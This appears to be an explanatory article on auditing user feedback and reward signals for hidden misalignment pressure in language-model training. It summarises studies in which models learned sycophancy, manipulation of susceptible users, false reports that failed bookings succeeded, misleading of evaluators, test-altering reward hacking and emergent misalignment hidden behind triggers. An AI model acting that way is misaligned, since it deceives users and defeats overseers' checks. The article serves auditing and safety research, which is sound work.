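# Auditing User Feedback and Other Production Reward Signals for Hidden Misalignment Pressure

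## How user feedback becomes a training signal

A reward-signal audit examines the feedback that a company uses to train and select its language models, to find out whether that feedback pushes the models towards behaviour nobody intended. The feedback includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, emoji reactions, records of which users kept talking, and the choices of paid raters who compare answers side by side. Any score that training uses to make some responses more likely and others less likely is a reward signal, and one taken from what users do is called a user signal.

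These scores are imperfect proxies. A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer, which doesn't guarantee that the answer was right or good for that person. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the difference between what developers want, which nobody can write down in full, and what the score measures. A reward signal exerts hidden pressure when it favours something inside that gap that its designers neither intended nor measure. The familiar example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

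### From text predictor to assistant

A freshly pretrained language model does little more than predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that responds to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, to distinguish it from the models that score it.

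Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to imitate example answers. Whoever writes or picks the examples decides what the policy learns, and the examples don't show it what to avoid.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one a rater preferred. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. DPO needs no separate scoring model, so an auditor has to look for problems mainly in the pairs.

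Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the responses a policy writes and makes high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Developers combine these methods in different orders. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an SFT stage, then six stages for skills and tool use, then RLHF for open-ended qualities that no automatic check can grade. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes SFT, then RL, then DPO. The order matters to an auditor because two stages can push the same trait in opposite directions. In the larger Apertus model, RL cut the average chat reply from 367 tokens (word pieces) to 253, and DPO then raised it to 495. An auditor who compared only the checkpoints before and after both stages would see that replies had grown longer, but would miss that RL had shortened them.

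### Turning preferences into a score

RL needs scores for a great many responses that no person will ever read. A reward model supplies them. Developers train it on preference pairs or user signals to predict which responses people will favour. For preference pairs the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

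Here r is the reward model's score, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The label doesn't record the rater's reason, so it is the same whether someone may have picked A because it was correct, because it was longer or because it praised the question.

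User signals seldom come as paired comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reactions that people leave on messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a response would receive one. A message without a heart counted as a zero, whether the user disliked it or never uses reactions.

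With the scores in hand, the usual RL objective is:

maximise the average of [w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …] − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Each r is one reward signal and each w is its weight. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Developers use the penalty because reward models are unreliable on text unlike anything in their training data, and a policy trained without it can end up producing such text. Some developers omit it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 models go through RL on automatically checkable answers with no KL penalty.

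In the ideal case this objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. For any two responses to the same prompt it comes down to:

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

The odds are the probability of one response divided by the probability of the other. With β at 0.2, a reward gap of just 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Real training only approximates this rule, but it helps show how the reward gap, the penalty, and how common each response was before training affect the result.

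### Where feedback enters

Feedback can act as a reward, as a filter on training data, or as a criterion for release.

The most obvious way to train on user feedback is to include it in the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes RL on a weighted set of signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

User feedback is a less visible training signal when it is used to filter training data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta builds the models behind its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A candidate model writes several responses to a real user's prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best one is added to the data for the next round of SFT if it clears a threshold. Two predictors of user behaviour contribute to the ranking, one estimating the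 chance of a thumbs-up and the other the chance that the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. The team had judged such predictors too easy to game to use as direct rewards in RL.

A filter exerts weaker pressure than a reward, but it works in much the same way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, makes a behaviour more common when that behaviour is over-represented among the top-scoring responses. Filters and rewards also overlap in practice. Han and colleagues optimised their policy by drawing four responses at a time and training on the highest-scoring one. An auditor who asks only for a list of RL rewards can miss the filters.

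User feedback also influences which models a company releases. An A/B test randomly assigns users to a new model or the current one and compares what they do. Nie and colleagues typically gave each arm 10% of traffic for a week and measured engagement. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test itself doesn't change the model, but a company that releases the winner, collects its conversations and trains the next candidate on them selects for whatever improves the metric. This selection can repeat with each version, and Meta's character models went through fifteen. A reward model can also evaluate candidates before any user sees them. Across ten model iterations, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the average predicted heart score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and the rate at which users gave hearts in live tests. They propose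 using the score to block releases, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

A/B tests catch some failures. A reward model preferred version 12 of Meta's character model to its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual range, but engagement depth was 2.9% lower in the live test. The test showed that the reward model was a bad predictor of engagement, though it could not have shown that engagement was the wrong goal.

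### Dilution

Hidden pressure can appear when the weights on the reward signals change, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer points out the flaw, and the other praises the plan. The primary reward signal scores the answer that praises the plan 1 point lower than the one that points out the flaw, while a thumbs signal scores it 2 points higher.

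At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. At 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. The two answers tie when the thumbs weight is one third. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.2, then by the odds rule the candid answer's share rises from 50% to 88% under the old weights and falls from 50% to 27% under the new ones.

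The primary signal still favours candour as much as before, but it counts for less. OpenAI believes that something like this happened in its GPT-4o update of April 2025, where changes that included a thumbs-based reward "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". A signal's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. At equal weight, a signal whose scores spread over ten points will dominate one whose scores spread over a single point.

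Han and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment. They trained three models with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied only the weight on predicted heart reactions.

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions in live test | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
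| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes arose because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. Unlike in the business-plan example, each reward model had its own prompts, so no response was scored by more than one of them. The reward models still competed because they were all used to update the same model.

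### What an audit has to answer

Auditing any signal requires separate evidence of which behaviours it favours, whether the model learns them in training, and whether they spread to settings where training never rewarded them.

A policy can fail to learn flattery even when a signal favours it. Other signals may outweigh that one, or the policy may produce too little flattery to begin with, since RL reinforces what the policy already produces. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the shift in a behaviour scales with p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's responses that already show it. Under the odds rule, the flattering answer's 0.2 advantage raises its share of responses from 50% to 73%, but a share that starts at 0.1% stays below 0.3%.

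Their experiments suggest that the reward gap is at least a good guide to whether optimisation will make sycophancy more or less common. For each prompt in which a user states a mistaken belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Averages can mislead under heavy optimisation, though, because the highest scores dominate. In theory, a few agreeing responses with extreme scores can make sycophancy more common even when the corrections score higher on average.

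Training can also produce a behaviour that the signal does not seem to favour. Nie and colleagues stripped all emojis from the text given to their reward model, but the average number of emojis per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of RL. They attribute this to the conversation histories in the prompts, whose style the policy copies. That is plausible, but removing the emojis does not remove the gushing tone that often comes with them, and the reward model may have kept rewarding that tone.

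To find out whether a learned behaviour has spread, a lab needs to test the model in settings other than the conversations that produced it. A model that has learned to praise business plans in chat may or may not be lenient when reviewing faulty code. Wang and colleagues review evidence that learned shortcuts can develop into broader misbehaviour, including deception, but knowing that this can happen gives a lab little information about whether it has happened in its own model.

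The effects of an over-generous reward model can also easily be mistaken for a habit spreading beyond its proper context. In one of the replies that Han and colleagues reproduce, the model answers a user's greeting with a farewell. The reward model had given that farewell a high score, so the fault lay in the signal, and training had probably rewarded goodbyes in reply to greetings too.

The audit works forward from the raw feedback to the finished model:

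1. Check what user ratings and engagement metrics reward.
2. Read the preference data before training on it.
3. Study where raters and users disagree.
4. Probe the reward models for unintended preferences.
5. Trace suspicious behaviours to the stage, the reward and the training examples behind them.
6. Test the trained model, including in settings far from the original feedback, and test the audit itself.

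## How a narrow reward can change behaviour in other settings

A hidden pressure matters more when it changes behaviour in more settings. A model rewarded for praising business plans may learn only that, or it may also go easier on essays and job applications, or pick up a related fault such as hiding its own mistakes. In the most extreme cases, training on one kind of bad behaviour has made models harmful on unrelated subjects. Researchers have produced all these degrees of spread in the laboratory. The most alarming results are hard for an auditor to apply because they come from the training data least like ordinary feedback.

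### The same habit in new conversations

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers used the top-rated sixteenth of conversations to simulate thumbs-up clicks and the bottom sixteenth to simulate thumbs-down clicks. They then updated the model for the next round using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single labelled responses instead of preference pairs.

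The team built four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit and wanted encouragement. In the second, they asked whether to try something risky for the first time. In the third, they asked political questions that revealed their own views. In the fourth, they wanted to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed and only the model could see the error. The model had been safety-trained and mostly behaved well at first. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging the harmful habits, leaving out the dangers of the risky choices, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. Google's Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

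Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging their gambling, so a repeat of the therapy experiment used a mixed population of users. The model received notes on each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature keeps. Notes on susceptible users described them as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and their simulated ratings rewarded encouragement of the habit. Notes on everyone else described independent people, whose ratings did not reward it. Treating all users alike would lose reward with one group or the other. The model learned to use the notes to encourage the habit in susceptible users while behaving properly with everyone else, even when susceptible users made up only 2% of the population.

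Selection helps explain how such a small group could matter. If the top sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations become positive examples, and the susceptible 2% of users give the highest ratings, those users can supply nearly a third of the positive examples.

The cue need not relate to vulnerability. In one follow-up, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, red or blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from descriptions of gullible people. Williams and colleagues suspect this is because a safety-trained model takes extra care with somebody described as gullible. In another follow-up, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to work out from later replies which group a user belonged to. It made more mistakes, and 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, against 20% with the others. When a model can't tell which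 users want validation, it may become readier to endorse everyone, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*.

The learned behaviour carried over easily to kinds of problem left out of training. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores matched the original's. Averaging scores over generic prompts will not reveal behaviour that depends on a note about the user.

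The fixes also had mixed results. Making safety data as much as 75% of the training mix did little to stop the harmful replies in the therapy setting, but it improved the benchmark scores. Raising the scores while leaving most of the harm in place is arguably worse than doing nothing. Using GPT-4o-mini to screen out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

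No real people took part in the experiment. Its setup was also unrealistic in that the booking tool never worked, and people who took up a risky activity reliably enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly. The experiment is good evidence about what RL can learn from a susceptible minority, but it provides no evidence about how large that minority is in a real service.

### From one fault to a related one

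One model in the same study was trained only on advice about risky choices, but in the booking setting it consistently told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Playing down the dangers of smoking and misreporting an error both please the user for the moment, so an auditor who finds a reward for one should probably test for the other.

The rewarded behaviour doesn't have to be a fault to cause problems in other settings. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training a model for warmth raises factual sycophancy in emotional contexts. Users plausibly reward warmth, and a rater who prefers the warmer of two accurate answers has made no mistake. An auditor who searched the preferred responses for bad ones would therefore find nothing wrong. The sycophancy would appear only in tests where an upset user states something false.

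Raters can also reward persuasiveness when they mean to reward correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people instead of simulators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Hired evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and could earn more for correct judgements.

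The team used three rewards. The first was a reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. The second was a reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments like those in the reading task. The third, for programming, was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly wrote a few easy tests. Correctness barely improved with any of the three rewards.

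| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to inspect, and its faulty programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Training had never used those tests, so the behaviour had spread from satisfying an automatic check to getting past a person. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. A similar detector had found deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly in earlier work, but this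 one did little better than guessing on their model.

These numbers need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the reading model was given only the opening of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, the opening didn't contain enough information to determine the answer in 86 to 89% of cases. The reward models were given none of the passage. Training could therefore teach the model little except how to sound right, since it usually lacked the information to answer and the reward models had no text to check its answers against.

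Chandna and colleagues then reran training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full story, used a newer base model and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text can't explain the whole original result, so the choice of model or prompt must have mattered too. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, where cut-off prompts affected roughly a third of problems. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users.

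Wen and colleagues replied that real judges are also short of time and information, and that they had neither prompted nor directly rewarded deception. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of weak supervision, but it gives little reason to apply its percentages to ordinary RLHF. An auditor can apply the concern behind this dispute to any reward signal by asking whether the person or model giving the score could have checked the answer. If nobody could, the signal is likely to reward persuasion.

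### Broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues described a much wider spread in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Broadly harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of bad example is called emergent misalignment. Benign versions of the same data don't produce comparable effects, so extra training alone is not the cause.

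*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) repeated the experiment with wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. The team asked 44 unrelated questions and counted only answers that showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than cartoonishly wrong ones, partly because the cartoonish ones also taught the model to give absurd answers, which the team graded as incoherent. Someone skimming the data would also be more likely to miss the subtle errors.

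In those experiments the model imitated bad answers, which is not how training on user feedback works. The team's RL experiment is closer to what a reward-signal audit examines, because the model received only a score for its own answers and had no bad examples to copy. The team trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Broad misalignment still followed in many of the domains, and the effect was stronger in a version of the model without safety training.

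When training sets mixed good and bad data, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75% bad examples. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that some bad examples contribute more than others.

Narrow harmful training may affect behaviour in other domains more strongly in reward models than in the policies they train. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that narrow harmful fine-tuning reversed reward models' preferences in domains absent from the training data, while a benign control did not. After the harmful training, reward models favoured the wrong response in 87.6 to 97.6% of comparisons. A language model did so in 54 to 56% after SFT and 67 to 71% after DPO, up from 24.8% at the start. General capability held up, so an ordinary accuracy benchmark might not reveal the problem.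 If a lab then ran RL against such a reward model, it would be rewarding harm in those other domains.

Something similar can happen without a lab supplying bad data. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in its reward to score well without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that check its code. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025, reports that a model misbehaved more widely after it learned to hack its rewards. Paulo and colleagues list reward hacking, along with insecure code and bad medical advice, as a source of harmful responses in unrelated contexts. The finding is uncomfortable for companies because the training environments came from production.

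OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on programming tests about 80% of the time because its grader did not detect the cheating. The model scored 0% on their test of broad misalignment. But it was more likely than a similar model that had not learned to cheat to state answers confidently when finding them would have required a tool it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of its objective. GPT-4o showed the same two changes after SFT on examples of cheating, and also became more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended. These faults are closer to the original cheating than hostility on unrelated subjects would be. The o3-mini case also shows that a model can become less honest and still score zero on a test for the most extreme outcome.

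### Why training on one fault can bring others

The leading explanation is that training strengthens a character, or persona, that the model already contains. To predict what villains, satirists and frauds say in its training text, a language model needs some internal representation of how they talk. Fine-tuning on bad advice can then reduce the model's error in two ways. The model can learn to be wrong about a particular subject, such as car repairs, or it can become more like a character who gives bad advice. The second change improves the fit to every training example at once, but it also gives the model the character's other habits.

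Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into features people can describe. They compared activations before and after training on wrong answers, then strengthened each of the 1,000 most promising of 2.1 million features. The most effective feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed them. References to playing a "bad boy" character also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

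Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also found related features in four open models. In one of them, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. However, the features that changed most during training were not reliably the ones that caused the misalignment. Several quite different features could produce it, so explaining it by one evil persona is too simple.

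If the persona account is right, the behaviour that spreads depends on the kind of character that would have earned the reward. Writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user suggests a malicious character. A reward for flattery might strengthen a character that is eager to please, one that would agree with false statements and conceal bad news but not want to hurt anyone. This is conjecture, and neither study tested it on user feedback, but an eager-to-please character fits the results from warmth training and simulated bookings better than a malicious one does.

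### What narrows the spread

Context during training affects whether misalignment spreads. In the original experiments, models did not become broadly misaligned when trained with prompts that gave an educational reason for the insecure code. The code was just as insecure, but supplying it no longer implied bad intent.

Inoculation prompting applies this observation. Developers add an instruction to the training prompt that names or requests the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they deploy the model. For a dataset full of undeserved praise, the instruction might tell the model to praise every plan regardless of merit. The praise then counts as following instructions, so training puts less pressure on the model to flatter users in general. With hidden pressures, someone has to discover the behaviour before developers can name it, so inoculation prompting can make use of an audit's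 findings but cannot replace the audit.

Other methods try to confine the change during training. Developers can penalise drift from the starting model, mix in safe examples, or remove the internal concepts linked to the unwanted trait. Paulo and colleagues report that Kaczér and colleagues evaluated several such techniques and found none that perfectly preserved the narrow behaviour while preventing the broad one. This limitation is less serious for an AI company, because it rarely wants to keep the narrow behaviour either.

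A small amount of further training can remove most of the measured misalignment. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment on their main test to 0.1%, and training it on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Yet the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Later training that doesn't target the original habit can apparently suppress broad misalignment while leaving more of that habit in place. A clean test result at the end of a long training pipeline is therefore weak evidence that no earlier stage taught anything harmful.

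Some of these fixes may also conceal the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. The model would then pass a standard test but still misbehave when a prompt contained the right cue. The therapy chatbot's notes about users acted as a similar cue. An auditor testing an inoculated model should use both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training instruction.

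### How far this applies to everyday feedback

Nobody appears to have shown that real ratings alone cause broad misalignment. The documented effects of real user signals are narrower, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update and the misplaced goodbyes and less helpful answers that came with rewarding a model for heart reactions. One of the reward models used by Wen and colleagues learned from real preferences, but their study measured only misleading answers on two tasks, under conditions that are hard to generalise from, given the critique.

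Naturally occurring mistakes also seem to cause less misalignment than manufactured ones. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on vulnerable code from public repositories, poor answers to mathematics questions and other flawed human writing. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, misalignment stayed below 1%, and the feature linked to toxic characters was not very active. Vetter and colleagues selected web documents that strongly activated the harmful features. Training on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did.

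This is only partly reassuring, because ratings seldom teach a model to imitate human writing. They reinforce answers that a language model wrote in a question-and-answer format, the kind of text that did cause trouble in Vetter and colleagues' experiment. The RL results with o3-mini also show that a score can be enough to cause such trouble. Those RL experiments differ from everyday feedback mainly in the content and consistency of the reward. Their grader favoured inaccurate answers throughout, while people clicking thumbs-up mostly reward answers that are useful, or at least harmless, and other signals counteract the exceptions.

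We do not know how many exceptions are too many. The 25% and 75% figures come from SFT on one model, and Wang and colleagues say these figures are not a lower bound. In the same experiments, the toxic-character feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the behavioural test still detected nothing. That increase might be an early warning, or it might be too small to matter.

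An auditor who finds that a signal rewards flattery should expect flattery on new topics and test for related behaviours, such as false reassurance and concealed errors. The auditor should also test for broad misalignment, although it would be surprising if flattery alone caused it. Broad misalignment is more plausible when some of the highest-rated answers deceive users or put them at risk, or when the model has found a way to cheat its reward.

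In the missing experiment, a lab would train two copies of a model on the same responses, one with users' real ratings and the other with those ratings shuffled, and then compare them on questions very different from the original conversations. Companies with large chat services have the data to try it. Repeating the process over several rounds of deployment would be more informative, since each new model would influence the ratings used to train the next, but it would also expose real users to whatever the model had learned.

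## Checking what user ratings and engagement metrics reward

An audit begins with a list of every user signal a company collects. For each signal, the auditor needs to know who produces it, at what point in a conversation, and where it enters training or release. The table gives examples from Meta's assistant and character chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Cursor's code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live feedback.

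| Signal | Who produces it, and when | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Heart on a reply from Meta's assistant | Users who choose to react, often as a conversation ends | RL reward; proposed release check |
| Thumbs-up on a character's reply | Users who choose to react | Ranking of candidate answers for SFT |
| Another message within ten minutes | Anyone chatting with a character | Ranking of candidate answers for SFT |
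| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT | Users who choose to click | RL reward; A/B tests |
| Whether a Composer edit stays in the code | Programmers, as they keep or remove it | A/B tests |

The list should include signals the company tried and dropped, because the reasons for dropping a signal often describe its faults best. Nie and colleagues also trained predictors of hearts, thumbs-down reactions and written feedback on Meta's characters, but used only the two in the table.

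The reasons for keeping a signal need checking too. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention, meaning that a user is still active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. Users whose first-day rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. But this analysis compares different users, and someone who already likes the chatbot is more likely both to leave hearts and to come back. Getting that person to leave another heart may not make them more likely to return. The live test measured hearts, so it couldn't show whether increasing them improves retention.

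Users' purposes also affect what their feedback means. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) contrasts two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who are there to test models and often try odd cases. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs and mostly used them for everyday tasks. A reward model trained on the first group's choices may work poorly for the second group.

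### Who clicks

Very few users rate anything. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google, who rated roughly 200 of about 36,000 turns (0.6%) over nine weeks. The users who give ratings are also not a random sample, because satisfied and dissatisfied users press a feedback button more often than people with no strong opinion (*From customer survey feedback to software improvements*, 2025).

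Ratings can show a preference that readers don't have if some readers are more likely to click than others. Suppose a plain answer and a warm answer each please 60% of their readers. For the plain answer, 1% of pleased readers click thumbs-up and 2% of displeased readers click thumbs-down. Readers of the warm answer click three times as often. The table shows the results for 10,000 readers of each answer, along with a variant where only the pleased readers of the warm answer click more.

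| | Plain answer | Warm answer, everyone clicks more | Warm answer, only pleased readers click more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased readers | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 60 | 180 | 180 |
| Thumbs-down | 80 | 240 | 80 |
| Positive share of ratings | 43% | 43% | 69% |

A classifier that counts every unrated message as a zero, like the one Han and colleagues trained on hearts, would give the warm answer a 1.8% chance of a thumbs-up and the plain one 0.6%. If RL used the log-odds of those probabilities as a reward, with a weight of 0.1 and a β of 0.2, the warm answer's share of responses would rise from 50% to about 64%, even though it pleased no more readers than the plain one. Scoring each answer by the positive share of its ratings removes this error if all readers rate the warm answer more often, but not if only pleased readers do.

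More clicks of the same kind won't fix this. If q is the share of readers who are pleased, u is how often pleased readers click thumbs-up, and d is how often displeased readers click thumbs-down, then:

thumbs-ups per reader = q × u

thumbs-downs per reader = (1 − q) × d

The company observes only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, which aren't enough to determine three unknowns: the share of readers the answer pleases, the share of pleased readers who click thumbs-up (u), and the share of the other readers who click thumbs-down (d). For example, rates of 1.8% thumbs-up and 0.8% thumbs-down fit an answer that pleases 60% of readers, with u at 3% and d at 2%, and fit equally well an answer that pleases 90%, with u at 2% and d at 8%.

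Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, used a simulation to measure how far selection bias skews average ratings. They took a public dataset, treated GPT-4's scores as true quality, and added simulated biased ratings. Their correction groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights each estimate by the topic's share of all conversations instead of its share of rated ones. The plain average of the ratings missed true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. The corrected estimate missed by 4 to 13 points, but only when they gave the model rough estimates of how often pleased and displeased users respond. Without those estimates, every version they tried missed by 22 to 33 points.

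In the two equations, the raw counts mix quality with the urge to click. This suggests that an operator can't get what the correction needs from the feedback channel alone, although Morandi and Viswanathan say it can. Evidence from outside the channel is safer. A lab can have reviewers grade a random sample of unrated conversations alongside the rated ones, without telling them which are which. It can also survey randomly chosen users, though being asked prompts some people to respond and annoys others.

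The mix of raters can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Conversations with this potential became more common over the year, but the researchers can't tell whether users' behaviour changed or different users began rating. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people click to complain about them, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings. The results of a check on last year's thumbs data may therefore not hold for this year's.

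### What the clickers approve of

Even a representative set of ratings would reward some harmful answers, because users can't mark down a harm they haven't noticed. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, in every category they measured. Conversations where users appeared to have adopted a false belief were also rated above average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or moral judgements in ways that betrayed their own values, probably because many of these users had said they regretted it.

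These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, the result gives auditors a simple test. They can classify rated conversations for a suspected fault, then compare the approval rates with and without it. Sharma and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling with a standard Anthropic preference model on 360 artificial prompts, and the rate of disempowering replies changed little. Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be a worse guide here than a reward model trained to favour honesty and harmlessness, though the two tests used very different conversations.

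Users also penalize some good answers. *WildReward* (2026), which extracts feedback from the WildChat logs, reports that users complain when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor gave lower scores to valid refusals for the same reason. Filtering out these examples with a safety classifier barely helped, so they kept them and relied on a separate safety reward. Safety violations rose from 11.4% in the baseline to 12.8% and 12.7% in the two models trained on hearts. An auditor can collect the negative ratings that follow refusals and have reviewers judge how many of those refusals were correct.

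### Four biases in the character chatbots

Four faults in Meta's user signals help explain why Nie and colleagues kept them out of RL. An auditor can look for each fault in the raw data before anyone trains a reward model.

One problem is delayed feedback. Users often skip rating an early clarifying question, then give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer it leads to. A predictor of thumbs-ups learns to score a long answer above a useful question. The auditor can check for this by comparing the final ratings of similar conversations with and without an early question. If the conversations with questions get better final ratings but the questions score badly, the wrong message is getting the credit. The models that Han and colleagues trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

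Thumbs-ups also cluster at the friendly endings of conversations, when people say thank you and good night, so the predictor learns to reward flattery and goodbyes. The auditor should compare messages from the same point in a conversation, with and without the pleasantries. The auditor can also remove each conversation's last reply and rank the remaining responses again. If the ranking changes a lot, the signal mostly reflected how conversations end.

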